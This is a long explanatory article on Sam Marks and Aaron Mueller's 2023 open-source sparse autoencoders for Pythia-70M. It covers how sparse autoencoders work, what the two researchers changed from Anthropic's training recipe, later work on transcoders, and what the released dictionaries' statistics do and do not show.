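# Sam Marks and Aaron Mueller's open-source sparse autoencoders for Pythia-70M, and what reproducing Anthropic's method taught

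## What was released in December 2023, and what was it reproducing?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a neural network computes its outputs by taking the network apart into smaller pieces. One of its main tools since 2023 is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that a researcher trains on the internal activity of a language model, hoping that the pieces it finds will make more sense to a person than the model's own pieces do. The AI company Anthropic drew wide attention to the method in October 2023 with a long paper about a tiny model of its own. Two months later, on 5 December 2023, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks posted *Some open-source dictionaries and dictionary learning infrastructure*. In it he and his collaborator Aaron Mueller gave away twelve SAEs for a public model, Pythia-70M, along with their training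 code. ("Dictionary" is the field's other word for a trained SAE, after the list of directions it learns.)

Marks and Mueller trained the dictionaries because they needed some for another project. Marks expected other people to need them too. Each dictionary takes some effort to train, and an experiment is easier to reproduce if everyone can load the same one. He guessed that the dictionaries were "decent, but not amazing", good enough to start a project with and replace once better ones were available.

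### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every part of the model produces a vector of numbers called its activation. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, some of these parts are multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers. An MLP layer uses its input to compute the values of a hidden layer of units called neurons, then compresses the result into an output vector and adds it to the residual stream, the model's running state.

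It is often hard to tell what a model has detected in its input from which neurons are active, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In an older example, one neuron in the image model Inception v1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

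The leading explanation in 2023 was superposition. In this account, a network represents more features (properties of its input) than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction across many neurons. Directions at right angles do not interfere with each other, but a 512-dimensional space has only 512 of them, so any further features need directions that overlap with others. The overlap causes little interference if each feature is rare, because two overlapping features will then seldom be present together. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), an earlier Anthropic paper, demonstrated this with small networks and synthetic data. One network had five features to store in two dimensions, and it stored more than two of them once they were sparse enough. If real language models do the same, their meaningful units are directions, and each neuron's activation mixes contributions from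 many features.

This premise is less secure than it looked when Marks and Mueller started. Bricken and colleagues had already given a small counterexample, in which a single neuron does better on its prediction task by responding to two unrelated things than by responding to one, with no superposition involved. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions more generally that polysemantic neurons do not by themselves prove superposition, and that an SAE can find interpretable features even without superposition. The sharpest challenge comes from Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire. It attributes the famous polysemantic neurons of Inception v1 to flaws in that model's architecture and to weak tools. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026),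 reports that neurons are sparse and that short descriptions fit them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output. They found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

It is unclear how far this carries over to a model as small as Pythia-70M. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured the share of neurons a model must keep on each token to predict nearly as well as it does with all of them. In the Gemma 3 family, this share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models got larger, so smaller models looked less sparse. The smallest model in that study has 270 million parameters, about four times as many as Pythia-70M.

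### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE takes one activation vector, turns it into a much longer list of feature activations, nearly all of them zero, and tries to rebuild the original vector from that list. Anthropic's version has two steps:

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Here x is the activation, a vector of n numbers, and f is the list of m feature activations, with m usually several times n. Each of the m rows of the encoder matrix W_e detects one feature. Each of the m columns of the decoder matrix W_d is one feature's direction in activation space, and these columns are the dictionary. The vector b_d is a learned offset that the SAE subtracts at the start and adds back at the end, and b_e holds one threshold-like number per feature. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, which allows a feature to be fully off. The SAE's output, x̂, is the reconstruction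 of x.

Training adjusts the two matrices and the two offsets to make the following loss small, on average over a great many activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the squared error, the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. In the second term, ‖f‖₁ is the L1 norm, which for these non-negative numbers is their sum, and λ is the L1 penalty, which the researcher picks in advance. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. The columns of W_d must have length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the second term without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking the feature activations and lengthening the columns to compensate.

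A toy case with two dimensions and three features shows the trade-off between reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty. The feature directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), b_d is zero, λ is 0.1, and the activation x is (3, 4). The SAE could rebuild x perfectly from the first two features, with f = (3, 4, 0). The error is then 0 and the penalty is 0.1 × 7, for a loss of 0.7. It could also use the third feature alone. If the encoder rows are (1, −1), (−2, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) and b_e is (0, 0, −0.05), the encoder computes (−1, −2, 4.95) and ReLU turns this into f = (0, 0, 4.95). The reconstruction is (2.97, 3.96), with a squared error of 0.0025 and a penalty of 0.495. The loss is 0.4975, which is lower than 0.7, so training favours the solution with one active feature.

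The third feature also comes out at 4.95. A value of 5 would have given a perfect reconstruction, but 4.95 gives the lowest loss with this λ. The L1 penalty switches some features off and shrinks the ones that stay on, so some reconstruction error is built into the method.

### What Anthropic had studied

Bricken and colleagues chose about the simplest language model that still had the problem: a transformer with one layer, whose MLP has 512 neurons. A model this small takes little compute to train, so they could train it for a long time, on 100 billion tokens of The Pile, a large public text collection. It also probably has fewer features to find than a bigger model, and each feature's effect on its predictions is nearly linear, so the effect is easy to calculate. They collected the neurons' activations and trained SAEs on 8 billion of these vectors. The dictionaries ranged from 512 features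 to 131,072, or 256 per neuron. Most of the analysis concerns one dictionary of 4,096 features.

Their main finding was that the features were far easier to interpret than the neurons. A human rater scored both on a 14-point rubric. The median feature scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0 because the rater could not form a hypothesis about it. One feature responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and no single neuron does the same.

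*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) described much the same method in September, before Anthropic did. Both groups followed an earlier interim report by Lee Sharkey and others. Cunningham and colleagues worked mainly on the residual streams of two public models, Pythia-70M and the larger Pythia-410M, so their results were the evidence that SAEs are useful in models with more than one layer. They scored features automatically by having a language model describe each feature, then try to predict from the description where the feature would be active. SAE features scored higher than neurons and other standard decompositions, though the advantage shrank in later layers and had nearly disappeared by the last one.

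Their SAE was also simpler than Anthropic's. It had no decoder offset, and its decoder matrix was the transpose of its encoder matrix. Cunningham and colleagues reported that sharing weights this way did not hurt performance on residual streams but reduced it somewhat on MLP data.

Their code was public, and Marks linked to it. By then, Neel Nanda's *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* had also supplied two trained SAEs for a different one-layer model, along with what Nanda called a very rough training codebase. Marks and Mueller added SAEs for every MLP layer of a multi-layer model, trained using Anthropic's method with a few changes.

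### What was in the release

The model is pythia-70m-deduped, the research group EleutherAI's six-layer transformer with about 70 million parameters. The SAEs work on its MLP outputs, the vectors of 512 numbers that each MLP layer adds to the residual stream. Anthropic had instead used the hidden neurons inside the MLP layer. Marks and Mueller trained each SAE on about 800 million tokens of The Pile, a tenth of Anthropic's 8 billion activations.

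There are two sets, each with one dictionary per layer. Each dictionary in the set 0_8192 has 8,192 features, 16 times the length of the vectors it rebuilds, and an L1 penalty of 0.001. Each dictionary in the set 1_32768 has 32,768 features, 64 times that length, and a penalty of 0.003. Because the sets differ in both size and penalty, comparing them cannot separate the effects of the two.

A dictionary of 32,768 features needs two matrices of 512 × 32,768 weights each, or about 34 million in total. The six dictionaries in the larger set have about 200 million weights, nearly three times as many as Pythia-70M.

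The other half of the release was the code, a repository named dictionary_learning. Training an SAE requires hundreds of millions of activations from a language model, which the repository collects using nnsight, a Python library that was then new. Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman and others were developing nnsight in David Bau's lab at Northeastern University, and the lab's website also hosted the dictionaries for download. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus et al., 2024), which Marks and Mueller co-authored, explains the library's design. The user writes ordinary code that reads or overwrites activations at chosen points in a model. The library records these instructions as a graph of operations, then runs the graph interleaved with the model's own computation. In the paper's example, three lines of code set three neurons in Llama-3.1-8B to a high value, after which the model continues "The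 truth is the" with a word like "lie".

Because the recorded graph is separate from the model, the same code can also run on a remote machine that holds a much larger model. Marks was enthusiastic about this but warned that nnsight still had occasional bugs and memory leaks.

### The five measures

No single number shows whether an SAE has worked. Bricken and colleagues looked for one and found nothing satisfactory, so they relied instead on reading features by hand and on several indirect measures. Marks and Mueller reported a similar set of measures. The repository's later README, *dictionary_learning* by Marks, Karvonen and Mueller, defines most of them.

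**Mean squared error** is the average squared distance between an activation and its reconstruction. Lower is better. Anthropic's version also divides by the number of entries in the vector, which makes it 512 times smaller for a vector of 512 numbers. Figures from different sources can't be compared without knowing which convention each one uses.

**L0** is the average number of features active on a token. In the toy case it is 1. When L0 is low, a person needs to look at only a few features to account for an activation.

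**Feature frequency** is the share of tokens on which a given feature is active. Marks and Mueller published histograms of these frequencies, with one value per feature. The frequencies in a dictionary add up to its L0. With 8,192 features and an L0 of 41, the average feature is active on one token in 200. A few very frequent features can therefore account for most of a high L0.

**Percentage alive** is the share of features that activate at least once in a sample of 8,192 random tokens. The rest count as dead, so the measure can wrongly count rare features as dead. A feature that activates on one token in 100,000 has only about an 8% chance of activating in such a sample, and Bricken and colleagues reported that their own features typically activate on between one in a thousand and one in a million tokens.

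**Loss recovered** measures how well the reconstruction preserves the information the language model uses. It compares three values of the model's prediction loss (its average error in predicting the next token): L_model for the unmodified model, L_SAE with the activation replaced by the SAE's reconstruction, and L_zero with the activation replaced by a vector of zeros (zero ablation).

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_model)

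If the untouched model has a loss of 3.0, zero ablation raises it to 5.0, and the reconstruction gives 3.2, then the SAE recovers 1.8 of 2.0, or 90%. Replacing a layer's output with zeros may hurt the model unusually badly, which makes any other replacement look better, and Bricken and colleagues regard such percentages as overestimates for that reason. In Nanda's replication on a one-layer model, replacing every activation with the average activation recovered 25% of the loss, even though the average carries no information about the text.

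## What was changed in Anthropic's recipe, and what was tried and dropped?

Marks and Mueller kept the core of Anthropic's training method. They changed which activations they trained the SAE on, how they supplied those activations, and how training began. They also trained for a tenth as many steps, which moved the last reset of dead features close to the end of the run. They took one of these changes from Neel Nanda's earlier replication, which also contained a good argument for another.

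| | Anthropic | Nanda | Marks and Mueller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | One layer, 512 hidden neurons | One layer, 2,048 hidden neurons | Pythia-70M, six layers |
| Activations | Hidden neurons (512 numbers) | Hidden neurons (2,048 numbers) | MLP outputs (512 numbers) |
| Amount of training | 8 billion activations in 1,000,000 steps | About 2 billion activations | About 800 million activations in 100,000 steps |
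| Resets of dead features | Steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 | Every 120 million tokens | Every 30,000 steps, the last at 90,000 |
| New weights for a reset feature | Copied from a badly reconstructed input | Random | Copied from a badly reconstructed input |

Anthropic used 8,192 activations per step, and the totals imply that Marks and Mueller used about the same number.

### What they kept

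Like Anthropic, Marks and Mueller let the encoder and decoder learn separate weights. Nanda argues for this on the grounds that the two serve different purposes. A decoder column represents a feature's contribution to the activation, while an encoder row has to detect the feature without reacting to others that overlap with it. In the toy case above, the feature with direction (1, 0) had the encoder row (1, −1). If its encoder row had also been (1, 0), the feature would have switched on with a value of 3 for the activation (3, 4), although another feature already accounted for nearly all of that activation. Nanda found that a typical feature's encoder and decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of only 0.5, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are at right angles.

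They also kept the decoder columns at length 1. Both recipes use the Adam optimizer, which sets the size of each weight's step from running averages of its recent gradients. Simply rescaling the columns after every step undoes part of the update, but Adam's averages still include the gradient behind that part. Before each step, Bricken and colleagues instead removed the part of the gradient that would change a column's length, and got a small but real reduction in loss.

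The third thing they kept was resampling. A feature that is off on every input gets no gradient from the loss, because ReLU is flat below zero, so ordinary training cannot revive it. Anthropic's procedure gives such features new weights:

1. At each scheduled reset, find the features that have not activated in the previous 12,500 steps (about 100 million activations).
2. Compute the SAE's loss on 819,200 random inputs.
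3. Give each input a probability proportional to the square of its loss. An input with three times the loss of another is nine times as likely to come up.
4. For each dead feature, draw one input with these probabilities, scale it to length 1, and make it the feature's decoder column.
5. Use the same direction for the feature's encoder row, scaled to a fifth of the average length among living features, and set the feature's bias to zero.
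6. Erase Adam's running averages for all the weights that have changed.

The new features initially point toward inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly. Their short encoder rows make them activate weakly at first, so they disturb the rest of the dictionary less. Bricken and colleagues still saw sudden jumps in the loss after a reset, and training diverged if they reset features too often.

### What they changed

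Marks and Mueller trained on MLP outputs. They gave no reason in *Some open-source dictionaries and dictionary learning infrastructure*, but Nanda had already published one. The MLP layer in his model has 2,048 hidden neurons, and its output matrix compresses their activations into 512 numbers, so it must send at least 1,536 independent directions, three quarters of the hidden space, to zero. Activity along those directions can't affect the rest of the model, but an SAE on the hidden layer still uses capacity to reconstruct it. An SAE on the output avoids this and is four times smaller for the same number of features. Nanda thought of this only after training his own SAEs. He guessed, without testing it, that the output matrix would not much change which features are present. The argument applies equally to Anthropic's transformer, which has 512 hidden neurons and a residual stream of 128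 numbers.

The second change was to how activations were stored and shuffled. Anthropic ran its transformer on 40 million passages of text, saved the activations from 250 tokens in each, and shuffled all 10 billion together so that every batch mixed many passages. Marks and Mueller did not have the storage for this, since their 800 million activations would have taken about 1.6 terabytes per layer at four bytes per number. Following Nanda, they used a buffer that holds the activations from a few thousand passages. The SAE trains on random draws from the buffer, and once half of those activations have been used, the code runs the language model on new text to refill it, so new activations always mix with some older ones. Each batch still comes from far fewer passages than in Anthropic's setup, with more tokens from each. Bricken and colleagues list too many tokens per passage among the likely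 causes of dead features.

The third change was learning-rate warm-up. Marks and Mueller found that Adam caused too many features to die in the first few steps, before its running averages had settled. Adam divides each gradient by an estimate of that gradient's usual size. At the start, this estimate rests on one or two batches, so nearly every weight moves by a full step whether its gradient is large or small. A few such steps can push a feature below zero on all inputs, leaving no gradient to bring it back. Marks and Mueller fixed this by starting with a very small learning rate and raising it linearly over a brief period.

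### The reset at step 90,000

Marks and Mueller did their last reset nine tenths of the way through training, which left the new features 10,000 steps to settle, compared with 900,000 in Anthropic's training, where the last reset came a tenth of the way through. Several of their 0_8192 dictionaries had a large group of features active on a very high share of tokens. They suspected, "with very low confidence", that the late reset was responsible, because reset features tend to start out very frequent and 10,000 steps may be too few for them to become rarer.

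The guess is plausible because a reset feature has a bias of zero, so it is active on any input that points even slightly in its direction, which may be a large share of all inputs. But the timing of the last reset is unlikely to be the whole cause. The 1_32768 dictionaries had a higher L1 penalty and have a lower L0 in every layer. If they followed the same schedule, as the post suggests, their last reset was just as late.

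An experiment in Anthropic's informal research notes, *Circuits Updates* (February 2024), also points to the penalty. The team replaced L1 with a tanh penalty, which levels off as a feature's activation grows and so does not shrink strong activations. The resulting SAEs recovered more loss at the same L0, but they had many more very frequent features, some active on over 10% of tokens, and were much harder to interpret. Marks and Mueller did not report a run with an earlier last reset, which would have tested their guess directly.

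### Which tricks mattered?

Two weeks after the release, the interpretability researcher Arthur Conmy ranked five parts of the recipe in *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs*. He had trained SAEs on Nanda's one-layer model and compared them on L0 and loss recovered. His order was:

1. **Width.** More features gave a better trade-off between the two measures.
2. **Resampling.** Loss recovered rose sharply at each reset, while L0 jumped and then fell back to slightly above its old value. Giving dead features ordinary random weights worked much worse than a version of Anthropic's procedure.
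3. **Repeated warm-up.** Conmy cut the learning rate to a tenth at the start of training and again after every reset, then raised it over 1,000 steps. This improved loss recovered, though less than resampling did.
4. **Learning rate.** Lower rates killed fewer features early on, but those runs seemed to be heading for a higher L0 with no better loss recovered.
5. **Shuffling.** Three SAEs that he trained without shuffling the buffer did at least as well as his best shuffled ones.

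Conmy was surprised by the last result and did not recommend giving up shuffling. His documents still arrived in random order, so he had removed only part of the shuffling. Even so, his result is some reassurance that Marks and Mueller's buffer did little harm.

The ranking is weak evidence. Conmy wrote it up quickly, about a month after the experiments, and he had stopped many runs early. Most of them used about 245 million tokens, or about 3% of Anthropic's total. He also did not check whether the better-scoring SAEs were easier to interpret, which he considered more important than either measure.

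When Conmy asked about repeated warm-up in a comment on the release, Marks replied that the code had used warm-up only at the start of training, but that he had since added another warm-up after each resampling because of Conmy's post. The change makes sense because resampling ends by erasing Adam's running averages for the new weights, which recreates the problem that warm-up had solved at the start. The twelve dictionaries from December 2023 were trained without repeated warm-up.

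### What replaced resampling

In its later recipes, Anthropic mostly tried to prevent features from dying rather than resample them afterwards. A puzzle in Nanda's replication helped explain why they were dying.

About 60% of the features in Nanda's SAE were active on fewer than one token in 10,000. He could not interpret these ultra-rare features, and removing them barely affected the reconstruction. In Anthropic's main dictionary, 7% of features were ultra-rare and 4% were dead. Nanda thought the difference might come from his simpler resets, which used random weights. Strangely, the encoder vectors of his ultra-rare features nearly all pointed the same way, and 97.5% had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with their average. Their decoder vectors showed no such pattern. A second SAE, trained from a different random start, found the same encoder direction. When Nanda forced the encoder away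 from that direction, a new cluster formed along another one.

In February 2024, Anthropic proposed that the cluster is a by-product of the L1 penalty killing features before they become useful. On this account, the shared direction consists of a few neurons in the language model that are weakly active on all text. Because the SAE subtracts the offset b_d from its input, each of these neurons gives the encoder a nearly constant input. A weight of the opposite sign on that input works like a lower bias and makes the feature harder to activate. The L1 penalty keeps pushing features that never learn a useful direction towards zero, and they all learn to stay off in this same way.

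Anthropic had by then tried another fix for dead features, "ghost grads", described in *Circuits Updates* (January 2024). The method adds a loss term that trains dead features to predict whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct, and it replaces their ReLU with an exponential, which always has a gradient. Few or no features stayed dead, but the method roughly doubled the SAE's compute. A month later Anthropic reported that ghost grads helped a lot on one-layer models but made little difference on larger ones. It had also found a bug that applied the method to every feature at the start of training, and fixing the bug made the results worse. By the time of *Circuits Updates* (March 2024), other changes and bug fixes had made several of the team's earlier improvements unnecessary.

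The recipe in *Circuits Updates* (April 2024) uses neither resampling nor ghost grads, because fewer than 1% of features are dead at the end of training. The L1 penalty starts at zero and reaches full strength over the first 5% of steps, so features have some time to move toward useful directions before the full penalty pushes their activations toward zero. The encoder starts as the transpose of the decoder, and it no longer subtracts b_d from its input. The learning rate falls to zero over the last 20% of training.

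The change Anthropic considered most important lets the decoder columns have any length and multiplies each feature's activation by the length of its column in the penalty. Rescaling no longer lowers the penalty, so the length-1 rule is unnecessary. Anthropic did not test every change separately, so it is hard to know which ones keep the features alive.

Marks, Mueller and their co-authors still used the older method in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (March 2024), where they "closely follow" Bricken and colleagues in training the SAEs.

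Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (January 2025) does more to prevent dead features. Its SAEs use JumpReLU, which passes a value through unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise outputs zero. The initial biases make about 10,000 features active on every input, and the sparsity penalty then increases throughout training. A small extra penalty on inactive features gives them a gradient that pushes them to become active again, which the team found extremely helpful against dead features. The recipe also brings back the tanh penalty, which Anthropic had set aside a year earlier, and combines it with JumpReLU.

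### The entropy penalty

Marks and Mueller also tried two larger changes to the recipe and dropped both. One replaced the L1 penalty with entropy, a measure of unpredictability.

Marks and Mueller made entropy part of the training loss, drawing on Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, which proposed defining features as the simplest factorization of a model's activations. A larger dictionary takes more information to write down, but it may allow a sparser list of feature activations, which takes less. Anthropic measured the total information with entropy. On synthetic data, the best trade-off between information and reconstruction error came when the dictionary had the true number of features. Anthropic used entropy here to compare finished dictionaries, which it still trained with an L1 penalty.

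Some of their features never activated, and the others were active on nearly every input. Marks thought there might be a way to make the idea work, but he did not suggest a cause. One possible cause is that a feature can have low entropy without being sparse. If we look only at whether a feature is on or off, its entropy is 1 bit per token when it is on for half of all tokens, and about 0.08 bits when it is on for either 1% or 99% of them. An entropy penalty of this kind therefore doesn't favor rare features over ones that are almost always on. An L1 penalty does, because it adds to the loss whenever a feature is active.

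### MLP stretchers and transcoders

The other experiment, suggested by Max Li, looks better in hindsight. Marks and Mueller trained a sparse network to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. They called it an MLP stretcher because it imitates the MLP with a much wider hidden layer. In their example, an MLP with 1,024 hidden neurons gets a stretcher with 16,384. They reasoned that a feature might simply be a neuron in a large enough model. The results "seemed decent", but they did not pursue the idea.

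Six months later, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, studied the same kind of network in detail under the name transcoder. For an MLP input x, a transcoder computes

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

and training minimises

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

This matches Marks and Mueller's description of a stretcher on every point they specify: the input, the target and the wide, sparse hidden layer. The loss differs from an ordinary SAE's only in its target, which is the MLP's output rather than the SAE's own input.

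The different target makes it much easier to trace how a model computes something. An SAE on an MLP's output shows which features are present there, but each feature usually depends on many neurons, and the effect of an earlier feature on it varies with the input. A transcoder replaces those neurons with a small number of active features. The direct contribution of an earlier transcoder feature to a later one is then the earlier feature's activation multiplied by the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector. If the activation is 4 and the dot product is 0.5, the earlier feature adds 2 to the later one's input before ReLU. The activation varies with the text, but the dot product depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every input.

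Dunefsky and colleagues also evaluated their transcoders, whereas the stretchers were never evaluated. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, they judged 41 of 50 transcoder features interpretable, compared with 38 of 50 features from an SAE on the MLP's inputs. On three models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders matched or beat SAEs in the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy. The accuracy comparison may somewhat favour transcoders, since the researchers tuned the learning rate only for them. In one case study, they worked out from connections, without seeing any of the text, that a feature in GPT-2 small responds to semicolons in citations such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

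Marks and Mueller were early, but there is little sign that the later work grew out of theirs. Anthropic described the same idea in January 2024, as one of three variations on "predicting future activations", and pointed out its advantage for tracing circuits. That note does not mention MLP stretchers. Dunefsky and colleagues cite both the repository and Anthropic's note as earlier proposals that nobody had explored in detail, and they credit a conversation with Joshua Batson, who co-wrote the note, as their inspiration.

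A stretcher imitates a single MLP layer. In 2025 Anthropic made a more elaborate version, the cross-layer transcoder, central to its circuit tracing. Each transcoder feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The researchers use these features to build attribution graphs, which partly trace the steps from a prompt to the model's response. In *On the biology of a large language model*, they applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then a commercial Anthropic model, and tested the resulting hypotheses by intervening on the model. Anthropic acknowledged in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that the method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short, simple prompts, and that a person needs a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of a few dozen words.

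## How good were the dictionaries, and what did their statistics hide?

Marks's verdict of "decent, but not amazing" covered two sets of dictionaries with opposite problems. In the later layers of 0_8192, far too many features are active on each token. In 1_32768 few are active, but most never activated in the test sample, and the reconstructions recover much less of the loss. *Some open-source dictionaries and dictionary learning infrastructure* gives these figures:

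| Layer | L0, 0_8192 | L0, 1_32768 | Alive, 0_8192 | Alive, 1_32768 | Loss recovered, 0_8192 | Loss recovered, 1_32768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 2.9 | 99.8% | 17.4% | 98.4% | 94.6% |
| 1 | 44.7 | 11.3 | 88.7% | 15.9% | 92.4% | 76.8% |
| 2 | 62.2 | 16.4 | 58.7% | 11.8% | 86.7% | 72.4% |
| 3 | 175.3 | 39.9 | 58.8% | 22.6% | 90.2% | 76.5% |
| 4 | 174.1 | 29.2 | 80.6% | 19.0% | 92.7% | 81.6% |
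| 5 | 235.1 | 43.8 | 67.2% | 13.0% | 97.2% | 93.1% |

Marks and Mueller concluded that the L1 penalty for 1_32768 had been too large. Its dictionaries have four times as many features as those in 0_8192, but fewer live features in every layer except layer 3.

Most measures get worse from the early layers to the late ones. Arthur Conmy suggested that this is because Pythia's activations grow from layer to layer. If every activation doubles in size, the squared error in the loss quadruples but the L1 term only doubles, so the same λ is half as strong relative to the error. A penalty that suits layer 0 would then be too weak for layer 5. The repository later gained an option to rescale activations to a standard size before training. Its README, as reproduced by the software index Ecosyste.ms, describes this as very helpful for reusing settings across layers.

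### The less accurate set looked more interpretable

The 0_8192 dictionaries have a higher loss recovered than the 1_32768 dictionaries in every layer. But when Marks and Mueller looked at features from both sets, they thought those in 1_32768 seemed more interpretable, and said it was hard to tell. They suspected that the many very frequent features in the later layers of 0_8192 were uninterpretable but helped a lot with reconstruction, which made the statistics deceptively good.

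A commenter reported that an L0 above 100 is too high for Pythia-70M and gives mostly polysemantic features. Marks replied that the cluster of very frequent features was mainly to blame and that the others looked "pretty decent". He described four random features from layer 3 of 0_8192, at a range of frequencies below the cluster:

- **Feature 138** (0.3% of tokens) activates on the newline that ends the "field of the invention" section in patent applications. Marks thought it very likely predicts the heading that always comes next.
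- **Feature 27** (0.9%) seems to activate on "is" in the phrase "this is".
- **Feature 4** (2.6%) looks messy at first, but seems to activate on the last token of multi-token words in informative file and variable names.
- **Feature 56** (3.5%) looks very polysemantic. It activates on some LaTeX terms, on words between periods in web addresses and code, and on other text with no obvious pattern.

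The most frequent of the four features is also the hardest to interpret. This fits the suspicion about the cluster, but four features are too few to show a trend. The first two descriptions also look too narrow. A patent application has one such newline, and patents are a small part of The Pile, so these newlines cannot make up one token in 333. Similarly, 0.9% is about how often "is" appears in English, with or without "this" before it. The descriptions probably fit each feature's strongest activations and miss many weaker ones.

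Marks and Mueller's features were much more frequent overall than Anthropic's or Nanda's. They generally suspected that rarer features would be better, but high frequency is not always a bad sign. After layer 0, few of their features seemed to activate on only one particular token, as many of Anthropic's do, and they thought that more interesting features might also tend to be more frequent.

### Removing the frequent features

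The layer 3 dictionary in 0_8192 has an L0 of 175 and about 4,800 live features, so its average live feature is active on about 3.6% of tokens. In the 1_32768 dictionary for the same layer, the average is about 0.5%.

A commenter asked how the loss recovered would change without the high-frequency features. Marks decided to remove them from the layer 3 dictionary until its L0 fell below 40, to match 1_32768. He predicted that the result would be a bit worse than 1_32768, with about 72% of the loss recovered. To reach the target L0, he had to remove all 2,041 features with a frequency above 0.038.

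| Layer 3 dictionary | L0 | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 0_8192, complete | 175.3 | 90.2% |
| 0_8192, without the 2,041 features | just below 40 | 77.9% |
| 1_32768 | 39.9 | 76.5% |

The removed features were about 42% of the live ones and contributed about 77% of the L0, but removing them reduced the loss recovered by only 12.3 percentage points. The pruned dictionary had a higher squared error than 1_32768 but recovered slightly more of the loss. Marks thought this suggested that frequent features are disproportionately useful for reconstructing parts of the activations that don't matter to the model's computation. He wondered whether it might be better to train with too low a penalty and then prune the frequent features, and hoped someone would explore this.

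The result covers one layer, and the advantage over 1_32768 is only 1.4 points. The squared errors probably can't be compared directly. Marks gave the pruned dictionary's error as 0.27, about six times the 0.044 in the release's table for 1_32768, but the 0.27 appears to predate a correction. On 7 February 2024 he announced that the squared errors in the original tables had been wrong and that the true ones were much lower. The corrected errors run from 0.003 to 0.032 in 0_8192 and from 0.0018 to 0.069 in 1_32768. Marks did not explain the mistake. If it inflated all the errors by the same factor, the pruned dictionary still has the higher error, but by an unknown amount.

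Pruning may also have raised the error simply by shifting the average reconstruction, since a feature that is active on many tokens contributes to that average. Adjusting the offset b_d would correct the shift, but Marks did not mention doing this.

Later research suggests that many very frequent features are useful. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, 2025) studied features that are active on more than 10% of tokens in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters. They deleted the directions of these features from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. It learned almost no very frequent features. When they instead deleted the directions of an equal number of rarer features, the new SAE still learned many very frequent ones. They also found that longer training did not reduce the number of very frequent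 features, which is weak evidence against the late reset as the cause of the cluster in 0_8192.

Some of these features track how far a token is from the start of its sentence, which is relevant to almost every prediction. Another group fits Marks's reading better because it lies along directions that account for much of an activation's size but have little direct effect on which token the model predicts. An SAE that ignored those directions would have a large squared error but might not lose much accuracy. Still, removing some features in this group changed how confident the model's predictions were. None of this shows that Marks's 2,041 features were useful, since he used a much lower cutoff on a much smaller model.

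Frequent features can also make an average interpretability score misleading. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out that scoring a random sample of features does not penalise an SAE for frequent features that are hard to interpret. In layer 3 of 0_8192, a random sample of live features would come mostly from outside the cluster, even though the cluster contains about three quarters of the features active on an average token.

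### What loss recovered and percentage alive can hide

In early 2024 Marks and his collaborators released a third set, 10_32768, trained on 2 billion tokens. It covers the model's attention outputs and residual streams as well as its MLP outputs. For each dictionary, the README gives both the loss recovered and the added loss, which is how much the model's prediction loss rises when the reconstruction replaces the real activation. Dividing the added loss by the share of loss not recovered gives an estimate of how much damage zero ablation does. The MLP dictionaries have these figures:

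| Layer | L0 | Alive | Added loss | Loss recovered | Damage from zero ablation (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 40% | 0.10 | 99% | 10 |
| 1 | 69 | 44% | 0.06 | 95% | 1.2 |
| 2 | 88 | 31% | 0.11 | 88% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 160 | 25% | 0.12 | 94% | 2 |
| 4 | 100 | 29% | 0.14 | 90% | 1.4 |
| 5 | 102 | 35% | 0.15 | 97% | 5 |

The dictionaries for layers 0 and 2 add almost the same loss, 0.10 and 0.11, but the first recovers 99% of the loss caused by deleting its layer's output and the second recovers 88%. The percentages differ because deleting layer 0's output raises the loss by about 10, while deleting layer 2's raises it by about 0.9. Rounding in the published figures means the 10 could be anything from about 6 to 21, but even 6 is several times layer 2's figure. A reconstruction that added 1.0 to the loss would still score about 90% in layer 0, but below zero in layer 2.

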